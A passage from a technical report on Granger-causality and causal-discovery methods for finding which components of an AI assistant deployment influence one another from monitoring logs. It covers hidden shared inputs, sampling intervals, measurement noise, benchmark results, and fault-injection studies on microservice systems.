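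The retriever still has no effect on the model. With a maximum lag of 4, the full regression includes all four relevant values of request volume u, so the true conditional index from retriever to model is zero. But x(t − 1) contains the same sum of four values as y(t), plus a little noise. Its correlation with y(t) is 0.63, compared with 0.35 for each single lag of u.

The lasso therefore adds the retriever first. If every series has a variance of 1, any penalty λ between 0.24 and 0.63 keeps x(t − 1) and drops everything else, including all four lags of request volume. Kock and colleagues' formula gives a λ of a little under 0.3 for the assistant's log. After this selection, the index from retriever to model is 0.51, and the F-test cannot correct it because request volume is no longer in the equation.

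Modified backward-in-time selection often makes the same mistake. Once x(t − 1) is in the model, adding any single lag of request volume cuts the error variance by about 1 per cent, while BIC requires 2.7 per cent. All four lags together would cut it by 17 per cent, but the method adds only one lag at a time.

An analyst can prevent this by keeping the known shared inputs in every equation and applying selection only to the other series. Four inputs at four lags would use 16 coefficients per equation, which is manageable with 196 usable rows. Post-double selection should also help, because request volume predicts the retriever's load well.

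### Low-rank plus sparse models

Even if the input isn't logged, its effects on many series may form a recognisable pattern. Suppose request volume reaches ten of the assistant's series after one minute and the other ten after two, with the same noise as in the first example. If request volume is hidden, the best forecast of each late series gives all ten early series the same coefficient, 1/11 (about 0.09). A single hidden input explains all 100 of these coefficients. They form a matrix of rank 1, because each is the product of one number for its row and one for its column.

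Basu, Li and Michailidis (2018), in *Low Rank and Structured Modeling of High-dimensional Vector Autoregressions*, use this to separate hidden inputs from direct links. They write the coefficient matrix of a VAR with a maximum lag of 1 as L + S. The low-rank part L captures the hidden inputs and the sparse part S contains the edges. The method minimises

½ · (sum of squared errors) + λ · (sum of the singular values of L) + μ · (sum of the absolute entries of S)

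A singular value measures the strength of one pattern in L. Penalising the sum of the singular values removes whole patterns, much as the lasso removes single coefficients.

The separation works only if L is not sparse and S is not low-rank. The two-component example violates this condition because it has one false coefficient, of 0.5, and a matrix with a single nonzero entry is both sparse and of rank 1. The method also caps the entries of L, so most of a large isolated coefficient ends up in S, where the analyst would read it as an edge. *Identifying Nonlinear 1-Step Causal Influences in Presence of Latent Variables* (2017) reports a similar condition from earlier work by Jalali and Sanghavi, who showed that direct links are identifiable if they are sparse and each hidden series interacts with many observed ones. The approach may therefore help with request volume, which affects nearly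 everything, but not with a processor that only two components share.

Basu and colleagues prove a bound on the total squared error that has two terms. One is proportional to (rK + s · ln K)/N, where r is the rank of L and s is the number of nonzero entries in S. If the assistant had about 60 true coefficients at lag 1, one hidden input would raise this term by only about 11 per cent. The other term reflects how hard it is to tell L from S, and it does not shrink as the log gains rows.

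Basu and colleagues simulated logs of 100 and 200 rows in which 2 to 4 per cent of the entries of S were nonzero. The false-positive rate here is the share of absent links that a method reported:

| Series | Rows | Lasso: sensitivity / false-positive rate | Low-rank plus sparse: sensitivity / false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 73.2% / 30.0% | 76.3% / 18.9% |
| 50 | 200 | 77.3% / 35.0% | 80.4% / 17.5% |
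| 100 | 200 | 59.4% / 25.5% | 60.4% / 20.5% |

The low-rank correction helps, but most of the selected links are still false. With 50 series, 200 rows and 3 per cent of the links present, the lasso would select about 58 true links and 850 false ones. The low-rank plus sparse model would select about 60 true links and 420 false ones, a precision of about 12 per cent. No significance test followed the selection, and adding one would probably improve these figures.

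The simulation conditions also favoured the method. The data came from a model of exactly the form L + S, and the penalties were set as if the number of hidden patterns were known. As Elvira points out, the method accounts for hidden effects without modelling the hidden series as processes with their own dynamics, and a maximum lag of 1 usually cannot capture all the effects of such series.

In an application to the daily volatility of about 75 financial firms, the sparse part had 298 edges before the 2008 financial crisis, 592 during it and 345 afterwards. The firms may have influenced each other more during the crisis, or the sparse part may have absorbed some of a shared shock. An operator of an AI system would face the same ambiguity if the number of edges doubled during an outage.

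### Partial Granger causality

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2008), in *Uncovering Interactions in the Frequency Domain*, proposed partial Granger causality, which uses the other measured series as substitutes for the hidden input. Barrett, Barnett and Seth (2010), in *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance*, show that it differs from the conditional version only in that, in the test for an arrow from X to Y, both forecasts of Y also use the present values of every series except X and Y.

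In the request-volume example, suppose the log also contains a tool server that receives the same requests in the same minute as the model, so that its load is u(t − 2) plus noise with a variance of 1. Conditioning on this load lowers the false index from 0.288 to 0.118, which still gives a statistic of 24 at 200 rows. If all eighteen other series received the same input in the same minute as the model, the index would fall to 0.0025, but a test at the 5 per cent level would still report the false edge in about 11 per cent of logs.

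The method therefore needs an input that reaches nearly everything at once. According to *Construction of functional brain connectivity networks from fMRI data*, Guo and colleagues acknowledged that it removes shared inputs completely only if they affect all measured series equally. Their main simulation, with five series and 2,000 rows, came close to this condition because the strongest hidden terms had the same coefficients in every series. The partial version recovered the correct network, while the conditional version gave very small values and missed a true edge. This is evidence that the method can recover edges masked by a shared disturbance, but it provides little evidence about false edges from delayed inputs.

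Conditioning on present values can even create a false edge. Suppose the retriever's load affects the tool server a minute later, and a brief network delay adds the same random shock to the tool server and the model:

tool server(t) = retriever(t − 1) + shock(t) + noise

model(t) = shock(t) + noise

All the random terms and the retriever's load are independent with a variance of 1. The conditional index from retriever to model is correctly zero. The partial test also uses the tool server's present load, which mixes the shock with the retriever's effect. Adding the retriever's past lets the test subtract that effect and estimate the shock better. The error variance of the model's load then falls from 1.67 to 1.5, giving a false edge with an index of 0.105 and a statistic of 21 at 200 rows.

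Barrett and colleagues show that the partial index cannot be negative, because adding X's past never increases the error variance of the best forecast. Guo and colleagues had reported negative values. Roelstraete and Rosseel re-examined the method on the same simulated system in *Does partial Granger causality really eliminate the influence of exogenous inputs* (2012). They also rejected the negative values but confirmed that the partial version removes hidden influences better than the conditional one, at least when the significance test resamples blocks of the data.

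The method does not reduce the amount of data needed. Guo and colleagues had ten seconds of recordings from 64 channels in a sheep's brain, sampled 2,000 times a second. They considered a model of all 64 channels problematic even with these 20,000 rows, and analysed only five channels.

### Arai's measure

Arai objects that partial Granger causality removes the noise that the target shares with the conditioning series, when the false edge comes from noise that the target shares with the source. His alternative separates the source's load into a part that its own past predicts and a new shock. With the retriever as the source and the model as the target, the simplest version is

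x(t) = b · x(t − 1) + ξ(t)

y(t) = a · y(t − 1) + c · x(t − 1) + η · ξ(t − 1) + ω(t)

The analyst fits the retriever's equation and keeps its residuals as estimates of the shocks ξ. These residuals then enter the model's equation, where η absorbs whatever the two components share through a delayed hidden input. The analyst tests whether c differs from zero. If the retriever really influences the model, its whole load should matter, including the part predictable from its own past.

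The measure cannot correct the request-volume example, because the retriever's load there is white noise. This means b is zero and x(t − 1) is identical to ξ(t − 1), so the equation cannot separate c from η. When b is not zero, only the predictable part of the load is informative about c, and that part accounts for b² of the load's variance. At b = 0.5 this is a quarter, so the test needs about four times as many rows as one that could use the whole load.

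More persistent request volume does not solve the problem, because Arai assumes that the hidden input has no memory. A persistent input makes the retriever's load predictable, and that predictable part carries information about the input's effect on the model. The test would count this as influence from the retriever. The measure also assumes that the target does not affect the source, which rules out a model that calls a retriever and then uses what it returns.

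Under these assumptions, the method works on long logs. Arai simulated two series in four cases, with or without a true influence and with or without a hidden input, 10,000 times each. With 1,000 rows, the new procedure was highly accurate in all four cases, while the ordinary test almost always reported a false edge when there was a hidden input. With 75 rows, the new procedure also produced some false edges, and it missed true ones more often than the ordinary test did.

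### Methods that mark an edge as possibly confounded

Another approach accepts that the log may not settle the question and draws different arrows for different conclusions. It comes from an algorithm called Fast Causal Inference (FCI), which removes links by testing whether two values are independent once others are known. The links that remain can have several marks, of which three matter most here:

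- X → Y means that X influences Y, possibly through steps missing from the log.
- X ↔ Y means that neither influences the other and that they share a hidden cause.
- X ∘→ Y means that Y does not influence X, but the log does not show whether X influences Y.

In the request-volume example with only two series, the correct result is retriever ∘→ model. A third series can show whether the retriever influences the model. Suppose a job that updates the search index adds to the retriever's load and has no other connection to the model. If the retriever influences the model, the job's activity will be correlated with the model's load two minutes later. If the two components only share request volume, the job's activity and the model's load will be uncorrelated, and the algorithm can mark the link as ↔. The retriever's own earlier load can be used in the same way as the job's activity, because it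 affects the retriever's present load.

The method tsFCI adapts this to time series. It uses the order of events to rule out arrows that run backwards in time, and it assumes that the causal relations stay the same throughout the log. A later method, SVAR-FCI, uses the same assumption to remove more links with fewer tests. According to *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023), nobody had yet compared SVAR-FCI on limited data with the version of tsFCI that allows influence within a row.

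Gerhardus and Runge (2020), in *High-recall causal discovery for autocorrelated time series with latent confounders*, found that these methods miss many true links when series depend strongly on their own past, because that dependence adds noise to the independence tests and makes real effects look small. Their method, LPCMCI, finds some likely causes early and conditions on them in later tests, which removes much of the noise. In simulated logs of 500 rows with 30 per cent of the series hidden and strong autocorrelation, LPCMCI recovered over 40 percentage points more of the true marks than SVAR-FCI for links within a row, and 10 points more for lagged links.

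The smaller gain on lagged links matters because these are the links a Granger test is used to find. *Causal discovery for time series with latent confounders* (Reiser, 2022) evaluated LPCMCI separately and also found that it performed worst on lagged dependencies between series. It did much better than random guessing but was far from optimal.

A three-river example shows the kind of errors to expect. Gerhardus and Runge ran the LPCMCI algorithm on three years of daily flow measurements (1,095 rows), varying only the number of preliminary rounds. Water from the Iller reaches the Danube station within about a day, while the Isar joins the Danube downstream of the station and cannot affect it. Rain is a hidden input to all three rivers. LPCMCI correctly marked the Iller and the Isar as sharing a hidden cause in every setting. But in some settings it drew a false arrow from the Isar to the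 Danube, and in one it attributed the Iller's real influence on the Danube to a hidden common cause.

With 200 rows, the second kind of error should be common, because the algorithm treats a correlation that is not significant as zero. Suppose the retriever affects the model with a coefficient of 0.2. Request volume, the indexing job and noise each contribute a variance of 1 to the retriever's load, and the model's noise also has a variance of 1. The correlation between the indexing job and the model's load is then 0.19. At the 1 per cent level that Gerhardus and Runge used, a correlation has to exceed about 0.18 to be significant, so the test would miss this one in almost half of such logs. The algorithm could then mark a real influence as ↔, and an operator might wrongly rule out the retriever as a cause of trouble.

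A narrower method, SyPI, looks only for the causes of one chosen series and needs two independence tests per candidate. Mastakouri and colleagues tested it in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for causal feature selection in time series* (2020) on simulated logs with 500 to 3,000 rows, up to eight candidate series and up to two hidden ones. Hidden inputs gave a lasso-based Granger method too many false positives for a sensible comparison at equal false-positive rates, so the researchers compared the two methods at equal shares of missed causes. SyPI finds all the direct causes only under strict conditions, including that each influence acts at a single lag.

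FCI and its descendants also assume faithfulness: two values are independent only if the structure of the system makes them so, not because two effects happen to cancel. *A Survey on Causal Discovery Methods for I.I.D. and Time Series Data* (2023) warns that LPCMCI may reach wrong conclusions when faithfulness fails. Software that regulates itself can easily violate this assumption. If an automatic scaler adds just enough servers to keep the model's latency constant when requests increase, latency will be uncorrelated with request volume in the log, even though more requests would slow the model without the scaler.

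## Coarse sampling, noise and changing conditions

A log that contains every component and every shared input can still give the wrong network, because monitoring tools record the system at intervals and with errors, and the system may change during the recording.

### Keeping only some of the time steps

Suppose a backlog of work passes from the router to the retriever and on to the model. Each component's backlog depends on its own previous value and on that of the component before it, always with a coefficient of 0.5:

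router(t) = 0.5 · router(t − 1) + shock

retriever(t) = 0.5 · retriever(t − 1) + 0.5 · router(t − 1) + shock

model(t) = 0.5 · model(t − 1) + 0.5 · retriever(t − 1) + shock

The shocks are independent and each has a variance of 1. If the monitoring tool reads the backlogs only at every second step, the previous row is two steps old. Substituting the equations into themselves gives

model(t) = 0.25 · model(t − 2) + 0.5 · retriever(t − 2) + 0.25 · router(t − 2) + shocks

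The router now has a coefficient of 0.25 in the model's equation, so a conditional Granger test will draw a direct edge between them if the log is long enough. In matrix terms, observing every second step squares the coefficient matrix, and observing every m-th step raises it to the power m:

| Steps observed | Coefficient of each true link | Coefficient from router to model | Correlation between the retriever's and the model's shocks |
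|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Every 2nd | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Every 3rd | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Every 4th | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Every 10th | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.38 |

When the data are sampled every fourth step, the indirect edge is stronger than the two real links. When they are sampled every tenth step, almost no lagged influence remains, and the connection appears mainly as a correlation within the same row.

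As with a hidden mediator, the influence is real but indirect. An engineer who interpreted the edge as direct influence might look for a connection that bypasses the retriever.

Elvira explains that the same thing happens when a continuously running system is sampled at intervals. Every indirect path adds an edge, and longer paths add weaker ones. If one component drives two others that have no path between them, sampling adds no edge. This holds only for a VAR with a maximum lag of 1. With longer lags, the sampled series generally need a model that also includes past forecast errors, and no VAR with a finite maximum lag fits them exactly.

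### Averages over a minute

A queue length that the exporter reads once a minute is a sample of this kind. Request counts and average latencies instead combine everything that happened during the minute, which makes fast influences even harder to see.

Suppose the retriever's load varies randomly from second to second, and the model's load equals the retriever's load two seconds earlier plus noise of the same variance. In a log of one-minute averages, 58 of the 60 seconds of retriever load that affect the model's average fall in the same row. The other two fall in the previous row, and they are the only ones a Granger test can use. The two averages within a row have a correlation of 0.68, but this doesn't show which component influences the other.

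Shorter rows restore the direction. The table gives the index from retriever to model with a maximum lag of 1, and the length of recording at which the edge would on average reach the Bonferroni limit for 380 tests:

| Length of a row | Correlation within a row | Index, retriever → model | Recording needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 0.68 | 0.001 | 14,000 rows, or 10 days |
| 10 seconds | 0.57 | 0.030 | 490 rows, or 1 hour 20 minutes |
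| 5 seconds | 0.42 | 0.103 | 142 rows, or 12 minutes |
| 2 seconds | 0 | 0.693 | 21 rows, or 42 seconds |

Exporting logs every five seconds instead of every minute helps detect an influence this fast far more than any choice of statistical method. When rows are one minute apart, a missing edge is almost no evidence against an influence that acts within seconds.

Averaging can also create weak edges in the wrong direction. If the retriever's load partly depends on its recent past, its next average depends on its level at the end of the current minute. The retriever's current average only roughly indicates that level. The model's average reflects the retriever's load over a slightly different period, so it adds some information and appears to help predict the retriever.

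Influences within a row can also cause false lagged edges. Suppose request volume affects the retriever a minute later, and the retriever affects the model within the same minute. Past request volume then helps predict the model even given the retriever's past, so the test produces a false direct edge from request volume to the model.

In *Composable Causality*, Ferdous and Gani (2026) simulated systems of four, six or eight series with both same-row and lagged influences. With 1,000 rows, a Granger F-test found 65 per cent of the true edges, but 67 per cent of the edges it reported were false. They attribute the false edges to the test's inability to distinguish direct effects from mediated ones. Same-row influences probably also contributed, in the way just described.

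DYNOTEARS, a method that also fits same-row links, had an average F1 score of 0.99 on these data. Part of this success came from the simulation, where variance tended to increase along the paths of influence, so sorting the series by variance revealed much of the structure. When Ferdous and Gani rescaled all series to the same variance, the score fell to 0.82.

### Measurement noise

Many metrics are noisy because they summarise few events. If 20 requests arrive in a minute and each has a 10 per cent chance of failing, the recorded error rate has a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, even though the underlying risk is constant.

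Elvira simulated the effect of such noise on a chain of five series, with self-coefficients of 0.2 and links of 0.6. Each log had 500 rows, and the conditional Granger test used a Bonferroni correction. The figures cover 500 runs at each noise level:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Estimated size of the 0.6 links in a long log | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
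| 0.5 | 0.49–0.53 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 1.0 | 0.31–0.38 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 1.5 | 0.19–0.27 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 2.0 | 0.13–0.19 | 0.38 | 0.94 |

Noise in a source series shrinks its coefficient roughly in proportion to the share of the recorded variance that is real. When about half of the first series' recorded variance is noise, its coefficient of 0.6 is estimated as 0.31. At the highest noise level, the test misses more than 60 per cent of the true edges, but nearly all the edges it reports are correct. This is reassuring for an operator who only needs the reported edges to be correct. The noise at that level is extreme, with two to four times the variance of the series themselves.

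Noise can nevertheless create false edges, because conditioning on a noisy series removes only part of its effect. Suppose the retriever's load is the router's previous load plus a shock, and the model's load is the retriever's previous load plus noise. The router's load, the shock and the noise each have variance 1. If the log records the retriever's load with measurement error, also of variance 1, the router's past helps estimate the retriever's true load. The index from router to model then rises from 0 to 0.105, which gives a statistic of 21 at 200 rows.

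A second demonstration by Elvira shows how such effects accumulate in a long log. The true system was again a chain of five series, with nine nonzero coefficients (four links and five self-coefficients) and two dependencies between the shocks. Elvira added measurement noise and fitted a VAR with a maximum lag of 3 to 200,000 rows. The lasso kept 25 coefficients, 16 more than the true system had. Some of them may be extra lags of true links, so there could be far fewer than 16 false edges. But no amount of data would remove the false edges, because they improve forecasts of the noisy series.

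State-space models avoid this by treating the true values as hidden and estimating the noise separately. One such method recovered the system in the 200,000-row demonstration exactly. Another, GraphEM, found every true edge in the 500-row experiment at all noise levels, but it also reported many false ones. Its precision was 0.60 without noise and 0.31 with the most noise, when it reported about 13 edges although only four existed. GraphEM counted every coefficient above 0.05 as an edge and applied no significance test, so a stricter cutoff would probably have improved its precision.

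Knowing which links are possible may help more than modelling the noise. Elvira also simulated electrical waves passing around a ring of nine heart sensors, a nonlinear system in which only neighbouring sensors can influence each other directly. Conditional Granger tests that didn't use this information had F1 scores between 0 and 0.75. In all nine combinations of wave pattern and noise level, a method that allowed only links between neighbours performed best.

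An operator could use traces to make a similar list of which components call which. But allowing influence only between the listed pairs would also exclude influence through a shared processor, which does not follow the calls.

### Eight kinds of imperfect data

The most detailed evidence on sparse methods comes from *CausalCompass* (Yi, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which tested eleven methods on data that violated their assumptions in eight ways. Its simulated VARs had 10 or 15 series and 500 or 1,000 rows. One of the methods, lasso Granger, fits a lasso VAR and reports an edge wherever a coefficient exceeds a cutoff.

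The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) and the area under the precision-recall curve for lasso Granger, each averaged over five data sets. A perfect score is 100 on both, and chance is 50 on AUROC.

| Condition | 10 series, 500 rows | 10 series, 1,000 rows | 15 series, 500 rows | 15 series, 1,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 98 / 74 | 100 / 100 | 92 / 72 | 91 / 84 |
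| Hidden shared inputs | 92 / 59 | 91 / 43 | 75 / 51 | 91 / 60 |
| Measurement noise | 86 / 48 | 85 / 67 | 62 / 26 | 81 / 34 |
| Missing values | 86 / 55 | 76 / 57 | 71 / 24 | 85 / 45 |
| Mixed data types | 82 / 51 | 81 / 58 | 71 / 42 | 75 / 52 |
| Changing noise variance | 90 / 59 | 98 / 79 | 83 / 57 | 86 / 70 |
| Trend and seasonality | 51 / 13 | 51 / 13 | 51 / 15 | 50 / 14 |
| Chance | 50 / 11 | 50 / 11 | 50 / 14 | 50 / 14 |

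The remaining two conditions only rescale the data. Giving every series the same variance usually made little difference, but with 10 series and 500 rows it raised the second score from 74 to 98. This supports the usual practice of rescaling before using the lasso.

Scores were usually lower with 15 series than with 10. A log of 20 series and 200 rows has more series and fewer rows than any of these, so the assistant's scores could well be lower.

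In the hidden-input condition, each pair of series had a 50 per cent chance of sharing a hidden input. With 10 series and 1,000 rows, lasso Granger's second score was 43, while cMLP, a neural-network method, scored 99 on the same data. A high score is possible despite hidden inputs because the ranking only requires false edges to be weaker than true ones. In a deployed system, a hidden input such as request volume could produce false edges that are stronger. Hidden inputs did more harm on a nonlinear system, where lasso Granger's AUROC fell from 84 to 60 when half the pairs shared an input and to 54 when nine in ten did.

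Yi and colleagues found that the best methods in most conditions used neural networks, but their follow-up suggests that for roughly linear data, a better penalty may matter more than a more flexible model. Across all nine linear conditions with 10 series and 1,000 rows, including the one without faults, cMLP had an average second score of 79, compared with 68 for lasso Granger. A version of cMLP that could fit only linear influences scored 82. Without its hierarchical penalty, which favours short lags, cMLP scored 52.

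Shorter rows did not always help in the benchmark. When Yi and colleagues cut the time between rows on the nonlinear system to half and then a tenth of its original length, lasso Granger's AUROC fell from 84 to 64 and then to 53. The maximum lag was only 3 or 5 rows, so shorter rows also meant the model looked back over less time. An engineer who switches from one-minute to five-second rows needs a maximum lag of 48 rows instead of 4 to cover the same four minutes. With 20 series, that makes 960 candidates per equation.

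### Settings chosen with the answer in hand

All the scores in the table are too favourable, because Yi and colleagues chose each method's settings by comparing its results with the true network, which an operator does not have. For lasso Granger, they tried two maximum lags and five cutoffs and reported the combination with the best second score.

A further test with 10 series and 1,000 rows shows how much the cutoff matters. Yi and colleagues searched automatically for the cutoff that gave the fewest errors. With missing values, lasso Granger then found 92 per cent of the true edges, and 9 per cent of the edges it reported were false, although its AUROC had earlier been only 76. With hidden inputs, it found 78 per cent of the true edges, and 10 per cent of those it reported were false. The coefficients therefore contained much of the right information, but an analyst might not have been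 able to extract it.

Yi and colleagues also tried a single combination of settings per method for all conditions, and report that their main conclusions stayed the same. But they chose that combination using the true networks too, and their conclusions are about which methods do best, not how accurate a method would be in practice. Ferdous and Gani tuned their methods on a separate simulated recording, but still against the true network, and say that the resulting scores are optimistic.

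A significance test doesn't need a cutoff chosen in this way. Neither benchmark included mBTS or post-double selection, so it is unknown how much accuracy these two methods lose under these faults.

Stein, Penzel and colleagues (2026) made a still broader comparison in *TCD-Arena*, with 33 kinds of broken assumption and about 30 million runs. They found that combining several methods can make the results more robust, which would suit an operator who cannot tell which assumptions a log breaks.

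### Releases, daily cycles and trends

Lasso Granger did no better than chance on data with a trend and a repeating cycle. Yi and colleagues added a steady rise to every series, ten times as steep in the tenth series as in the first, and did not remove it before the analysis. The assistant's log covers three hours and twenty minutes, so the morning part of a daily cycle would look much like such a trend, with load, latency and memory use all rising together.

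The trend harmed the lasso more than ordinary least squares. With the error-minimising cutoff, a full VAR still found 76 per cent of the true edges, and only 8 per cent of the edges it reported were false. Lasso Granger found 6 per cent of the true edges. This is probably because a strong trend makes all past values similar, so the lasso keeps a few that carry the trend and drops the rest. Subtracting a fitted trend, or the average for that time of day on earlier days, should prevent most of this damage.

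A release causes a sudden jump instead of a steady rise. Suppose a new model version goes live halfway through the log and raises two otherwise unrelated metrics by two standard deviations. The previous value of each metric is a noisy sign of whether the release has happened, so both values together predict each metric better than its own previous value alone. With a maximum lag of 1, the index is about 0.118 in both directions, and the statistic at 200 rows is about 24. The test would report two false edges.

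If the release shifts ten metrics, each adds little information beyond the other nine, and the index for a single pair falls to about 0.008. A full model would probably report none of these edges. A sparse model keeps only some of the ten metrics, so the ones it keeps look important again. Including the release time as a series in every equation removes the problem if the release shifts only the averages.

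A release may also change how components respond to one another, and adding more series cannot fully correct for this. Yi and colleagues simulated such changes by varying the coefficients over time, using 10 series and 1,000 rows. Lasso Granger's second score fell from 100 to 58 with moderate variation and to 32 with strong variation. But in Ferdous and Gani's simulations, a steady drift in the coefficients hardly affected any method, so the size of the change evidently matters. The safest approach is to analyse the periods before and after a release separately, although this would leave only 100 rows of the assistant's data for each.

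### Gaps, counts and error flags

Yi and colleagues simulated gaps by deleting 40 per cent of the values at random and replacing each with the last recorded one, as many monitoring tools do. With 10 series and 1,000 rows, lasso Granger's second score fell from 100 to 57. When they instead filled the gaps with a Gaussian process, which fits a smooth curve through the recorded values, the score was 94. Most of the drop to 57 therefore came from how the gaps were filled.

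Gaps in real logs are rarely random. An overloaded component, for example, may stop reporting just when its latency is highest. Ferdous and Gani compared random gaps with gaps that removed each series' highest values. Only two of the eight methods they tested accepted missing values. The better of the two, CUTS+, had an F1 score of 0.75 with random gaps and 0.62 when the highest values were missing.

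Error flags also lose information because they reduce each measurement to one of two values. In the condition with mixed data types, Yi and colleagues turned half of the series into zeros and ones, depending on whether each value lay above the middle of its series' range. This lowered lasso Granger's second score to between 42 and 58.

The loss is greater when a flag marks rare events. If latency is normally distributed, a flag for above-average minutes captures 64 per cent of the variance in latency in a linear model. A flag for the slowest 5 per cent of minutes captures 22 per cent, and one for the slowest 1 per cent captures 7 per cent. In a log of 200 rows, the 1 per cent flag would be raised about twice. Exporting the latency itself, where possible, is better than exporting only the flag. Large counts are less of a problem, but a count that is usually zero, such as failed tool calls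 per minute, behaves much like a flag.

### Tests outside simulated VARs

Yi and colleagues also tried the methods on data sets from other fields, and lasso Granger's results varied widely. Its AUROC was 97 on financial data with 25 series and 4,000 rows, 78 on brain-imaging data with 10 series, and 57 on Arctic sea-ice data with 12 series. On five gene-network data sets with 100 series and 966 rows, it scored 52 to 53, barely above chance. Most other methods did little better on the gene networks, where the highest score was 64.

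Rivers provide a test in which the true network is known with unusual certainty. For *CausalRivers*, Stein, Shadaydeh and colleagues (2025) collected flow measurements taken every 15 minutes for five years at 666 stations in eastern Germany and 494 in Bavaria. They used official records, remote sensing and Wikipedia to work out which stations lie upstream of which, and checked every link by hand. Each link also describes the effect of an intervention, since releasing water at one station would raise the flow at the next.

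The data have many of the faults described above. Rain is a hidden input to many stations at once, the flow has yearly cycles, and about 8 per cent of the eastern German values are missing. Water also travels faster when a river is high, so the delays change, just as delays between software components change when load rises.

The researchers applied a simple linear VAR to thousands of small groups of eastern German stations. They compared it with rules that need no statistical model, such as assuming that smaller rivers flow into larger ones. The table uses the same AUROC scale as before, and the F1 scores assume the best cutoff for each group:

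| Group of stations | VAR: AUROC / F1 | Best simple rule: AUROC / F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Five connected stations | 80 / 0.65 | 75 / 0.53 |
| Five stations in a single chain | 75 / 0.62 | 77 / 0.67 |
| Five stations, with a shared upstream station hidden | 72 / 0.60 | 66 / 0.48 |
| Two unrelated groups of five | 82 / 0.48 | 75 / 0.55 |

The VAR was the most reliable of the established methods and did clearly better than PCMCI, which had an AUROC of 65 on five connected stations. But it was only slightly better than the simple rules, and for chains of stations it was slightly worse than the rule that each river flows into the next larger one. In the groups of ten, where only 8 of the 90 possible links existed, an F1 score of 0.48 means that even with the best cutoff, many reported links were false or many true ones were missing.

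The VAR did almost as well with a short record as with a long one. For a region of 42 stations, its AUROC was 85 with all five years of data, 86 with four weeks of almost no rain and 83 with four weeks that included a flood. But four weeks of 15-minute data is nearly 2,700 rows, far more than the assistant's 200.

Stein and colleagues also chose the interval between rows, from 15 minutes to a day, by comparing the results with the map of the rivers. They acknowledge that this may overstate how well the methods would perform in practice. Rivers are also simpler than software in that water does not flow back upstream, whereas a model's output can determine which tool it calls and what it reads next.

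## Tests on cloud software with deliberately injected faults

Many online shops and booking sites are microservice systems, which consist of small programs that call one another over a network. These systems are the closest well-measured counterpart to an AI deployment with several components. In the usual experiment, researchers deliberately inject a fault into one service and check whether a method can identify that service from the monitoring data.

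### How microservices compare with AI deployments

Like the assistant's components, microservices queue requests, share machines and slow down together when many users arrive. Engineers record the same kinds of metrics for both, such as processor use, latency and error rate. *Root Cause Analysis for Microservices based on Causal Inference* (Pham, Ha and Zhang, 2024) describes systems of a dozen to hundreds of services, in which one fault can disturb many metrics and take engineers hours to trace. It also notes that services on the same virtual machine may be related even if they never communicate.

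AI systems differ from microservices mainly in that much of the influence between their components travels in text. If the retriever starts to return outdated passages, the model may give wrong answers at its normal speed and without any error code, so latency and processor use would not reveal the problem. A language model may also choose which tool to call separately for each request, so the links between components can change with what customers ask. Results from microservices are therefore much weaker evidence about influence through the quality of what one component passes to another than about influence through load, delay and outright failure.

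### Recovering edges from synthetic data

Pham and colleagues compared nine methods for drawing causal graphs on synthetic data, where they knew every true edge. One data generator used a VAR, and another imitated the metrics of real services with regression models trained on real measurements. The scores below are F1 scores, and an edge counts as correct only if its direction is right. PC is a standard method that, like FCI, removes links by testing for independence. The last column is the score for drawing arrows in both directions between every pair of series, which requires no data.

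| Synthetic data | Series | True edges | Granger | PC | Arrows between all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAR | 10 | 20 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| VAR | 50 | 100 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| Imitated service metrics | 10 | 19 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Imitated service metrics | 50 | 125 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

With ten series, the Granger map scored only moderately better than a map with an arrow between every ordered pair. With fifty, its score fell much further than PC's. Part of the fall is unavoidable, because true edges make up 22 per cent of the ordered pairs in the smaller VAR network and only 4 per cent in the larger one, but PC kept most of its score despite the same change.

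On the larger VAR network, the Granger map had on average 463 missing, extra or wrongly directed edges. Only 100 true edges could be missing or misdirected, so at least 363 of the errors were extra edges. If each test had a 5 per cent risk of a false positive, chance would account for about 118 of these. Many of the rest probably represent indirect influence.

A pairwise test would produce exactly this kind of error, and Pham and colleagues probably used one. They took the standard Granger implementation from statsmodels, a Python statistics package whose documentation describes the function as a test for two time series. The low scores are therefore evidence against pairwise maps of large systems, but they do not show how a conditional test on a sparse VAR would have done. In the simulation with 20 series and 200 rows, the precision and sensitivity of mBTS correspond to an F1 score of about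 0.66, on networks with nearly the same number of true edges per series. The two sets of simulated systems differ in other ways, so the gap in scores only roughly indicates how much conditioning and selection would add.

Settings may also explain some of the low scores. Pham and colleagues ran each method with its default settings, then again with settings chosen by BIC. On the VAR data, using BIC lowered the Granger score from 0.46 to 0.38 with ten series and from 0.18 to 0.10 with fifty, where the number of errors rose to 829. PCMCI, whose later version PCMCI+ ranked edges well in Adedayo's simulations, scored 0.12 and 0.04 on the VAR data with default settings. On a third type of synthetic data, with values from 0 to 5, it made 1,223 errors in a network that has only 1,225 pairs of series. So many errors suggest a poor match between the data and the default settings more than a weakness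 in the method's basic idea.

### Longer logs did not improve the Granger map

Pham and colleagues also varied the length of the data from 125 to 4,000 rows, or roughly 2 to 60 minutes. The assistant's 200 rows are near the bottom of this range, but each covers a minute, compared with about a second in Pham and colleagues' data.

Most methods improved on most data sets when given more rows. For example, FCI's F1 score on one network of ten series rose from 0.25 to 0.50. The Granger score stayed about the same whatever the number of rows, and PCMCI's often fell.

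Indirect arrows would explain why the Granger score did not improve, since additional rows only make them more significant in a pairwise test. Conditional methods can improve with a longer log. In the simulation with 20 series, mBTS missed far fewer edges with 500 rows than with 200. An engineer dissatisfied with a pairwise map should therefore switch to a conditional test before collecting a longer log.

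### Finding the service that failed

Pham and colleagues set up three demonstration applications on a cluster of four machines and sent them traffic from 100 to 200 simultaneous simulated users. Online Boutique has 12 services and Sock Shop has 15. Train Ticket, a booking system with longer chains of calls, has 64 services and produced 212 metrics.

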